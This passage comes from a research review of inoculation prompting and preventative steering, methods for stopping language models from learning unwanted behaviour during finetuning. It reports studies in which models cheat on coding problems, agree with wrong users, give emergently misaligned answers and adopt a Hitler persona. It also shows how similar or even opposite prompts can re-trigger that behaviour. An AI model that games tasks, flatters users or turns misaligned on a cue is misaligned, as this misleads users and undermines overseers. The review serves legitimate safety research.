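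In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a simple spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The test reviews reversed this relation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much less well.

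The counts in the restaurant data never changed, so a spurious correlation can have a contingency of 1 and still barely affect a model's ordinary behaviour. What the model learns also depends on which other cues in the prompt already predict the answer.

### Does the request block learning?

Both groups think the request makes the bad answer less surprising, so training has less to change. Bhalla and colleagues express the same idea for preference training by subtracting the prompt's effect on an answer's log-probability from what the model has left to learn.

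This is very close to Kamin's experiment, with the request as the noise and the model's general tendency as the light. Suppose that the behaviour has a strength of 1 in the training data. If the general tendency and the prompt learn at equal rates, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives these weights:

| Sentence added to the training prompts | Its weight before training | Its weight after training | General tendency after training |
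|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A request for the behaviour | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the request is removed, almost none of the behaviour remains. When it returns, so does the whole behaviour.

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that it speaks Spanish when the prompt says "You are Bob" and uses capitals when it says "You are Alice". They then finetuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the finetuning prompts prevented the model from learning to speak Spanish in general, about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish did. They report that such a prompt works only after a model has learned the association, as one would expect from blocking.

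However, "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals, and the researchers don't know why. A more precise test of blocking would vary how often Bob speaks Spanish in the first stage. If blocking is responsible, a Bob who nearly always speaks Spanish should prevent more learning than one who speaks it half the time.

Some weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In four sets of experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before finetuning also prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. *Conditional misalignment* reports that after DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B were trained with an inoculation prompt, cues could still trigger misalignment, and they triggered more of it when the training answers had been less probable.

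Two other results don't fit so well. On the equal-rates calculation, even an unrelated sentence should halve the general tendency, but Tan and colleagues found that such sentences did not prevent misalignment. Perhaps a model learns a general tendency much faster than it links a behaviour to an arbitrary sentence. Before training, none of Wichers and colleagues' requests made a Qwen 2 model cheat on programming problems, yet training with those requests reduced cheating. The requests may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples.

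The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also helps explain why insecure code does less damage when a user requests it for a class. The class provides an innocent reason for the code, but the prompt works without providing one, which prediction error explains more easily. However, a model could also treat the prompt as assigning it a role, in which case its behaviour with the prompt would be little evidence of what it is like without it.

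### When inoculation also removes something useful

Wichers and colleagues describe the effect of inoculation with a formula:

change without the prompt = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already produces)

The number k measures how well a change learned with the prompt carries over to ordinary use. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits and four combinations of data and prompts, k was usually close to 1.

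The formula applies to good traits as well as bad ones. Suppose a developer wants empathy but not playfulness, and the training answers score 80 out of 100 on both traits, while the untrained model scores 30 on both. Asking the model to be playful raises its playfulness to 75, but also raises its empathy to 70, because playful answers tend to be warm. With k equal to 1, inoculated training then adds only 5 points of playfulness, as the developer hoped, but it also adds only 10 points of empathy, compared with 50 from ordinary training.

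These scores are invented, but Wichers and colleagues had the same problem with this pair of traits. Their prompt worked well when the unwanted trait was brevity and the wanted one was playfulness, which are less related. Tan and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals less well when they inoculated it against Spanish.

Small changes in the wording of an inoculation prompt can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's arithmetic was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding the inoculation prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but the prompt was much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond". In some settings, the protection seemed to weaken with longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave on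 request after training.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If the model learns to link the behaviour mostly to the request, the behaviour should return whenever the request does. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with the 90 facts about Hitler, adding the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts as inoculation. Without inoculation, the finetuned models called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the special formatting. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. But when the roleplaying sentence was used again in testing, the rate was close to 100 per cent.

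Some of the models also called themselves Hitler after the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt called them direct and honest, but the original model did not when given the same prompt. With a different inoculation prompt for the Hitler data, only very close imitations of that prompt brought the persona back, so the result depends a lot on how the inoculation prompt is worded.

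*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a new token, with a name based on "quarantine", instead of ordinary words in the training prompts. Misalignment still increased when a prompt described the assistant as being in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode. Prompts with the opposite meaning to the training prompt often had the same effect.

A prompt can therefore work as a trigger even when its meaning should make the model safer. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) investigated what such prompts have in common in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They finetuned Qwen models on bad advice about medicine, finance, sports, law and security, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a special prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with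 the training prompt, though it may have given some of the latter simply because it was asked to be malicious.

They then compared each test prompt with the training examples, using a separate program to compare the meaning of the texts and, as a second measure, comparing the model's own activations just before it began to answer. For the smaller model, the rate of misaligned answers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the similarity of the activations and 0.67 with the similarity of the texts. When the unwanted trait was capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for texts.

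These correlations don't prove that similar activations cause the behaviour, and the researchers chose the layer that gave the best result. The method could still be useful because a developer who knows the training prompt could rank thousands of test prompts and try the most similar ones first.

Training a model on answers that are less surprising to it can reduce misalignment. In another experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, the researchers asked models for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and used the answers for inoculated finetuning. When the training prompt was present, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. But Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way from training on its own answers.

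Including reasoning in the training data may also help. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate with the training prompt was 18.4 per cent after training on answers written without reasoning, and 3.1 per cent when the training data included another model's reasoning. The rate was 6.3 per cent when the researchers kept the same answers but deleted the reasoning, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than training on the reasoning, such as the answers themselves or their format.

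Anthropic's use of inoculation in reinforcement learning has both of these advantages, because the model reasons during training and learns from its own attempts. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, but they tested without the inoculation prompt, so the figures don't show how much misbehaviour the prompt could still bring back. Anthropic has begun to use inoculation to train Claude.

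### Steering the model during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. Developers make a persona vector *v* for a trait such as malice, then add it while the model trains:

activation during training = usual activation + α*v*

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if developers add a trait's vector during training, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. When they stop adding the vector after training, the model should return to its usual character. They can also subtract the vector from a finished model, but by then the model has already learned the trait.

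Steering doesn't depend on the model understanding a sentence, so it could help with models that follow instructions badly. It requires access to the model's activations and a vector for the right trait. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Kaczér and colleagues compared steering with an "evil" vector to other defences, and the most effective was adding general examples to the training data that an aligned model would be likely to write and a misaligned one would not. Since that defence mixes harmless data with harmful data, it may still leave misaligned behaviour that a cue from the training data can trigger.

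### Comparing the methods

| Method | What developers must know | Main cost | Best evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove examples | Which examples are responsible | Retraining | Tülu 3's stock phrase disappeared | Can remove useful lessons |
| Add counterexamples | The cue | Writing new examples | Fewer denials of real inventions | Must contain the cue |
| Add general harmless data | Nothing specific | More training | Near-zero rates in standard tests | Training cues can bring the behaviour back |
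| State facts indirectly | The facts | Rewriting | Two-step score rose from 39 to 93% | Needs facts in a fixed form |
| Add intermediate explanations | Which words are surprising | Rewriting | Leak fell by 50 to 75% | Some leak remains |
| Reset upper layers | Where associations form | A second round of training | Two-step score rose from 39 to 51% | Small gains on real facts |
| Discard the largest updates | Nothing specific | Little | Leak fell by 96% in PaLM 2 | Unexplained, and tested only on single texts |
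| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted behaviour | A sentence per example | Less misalignment from several datasets | Similar prompts can bring the behaviour back |
| Preventative steering | The unwanted trait | Access to activations | Tested against emergent misalignment | Selected data worked better |

The best-supported methods for preventing harmful behaviour mostly require developers to know which behaviour they want to prevent. For example, somebody who finetunes a model on old bird names has no reason to add counterexamples about women's rights or a prompt that asks for Victorian opinions. Training on documents about a model's intended character, as Anthropic did with Claude's constitution, is less specific, so it might help with behaviour that nobody predicted.

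Developers who know which cue triggers the unwanted behaviour should include it when they test whether a treatment worked. For example, after treating a model trained on insecure code, they could ask it about the user's marriage both in an ordinary chat and inside a Python template.
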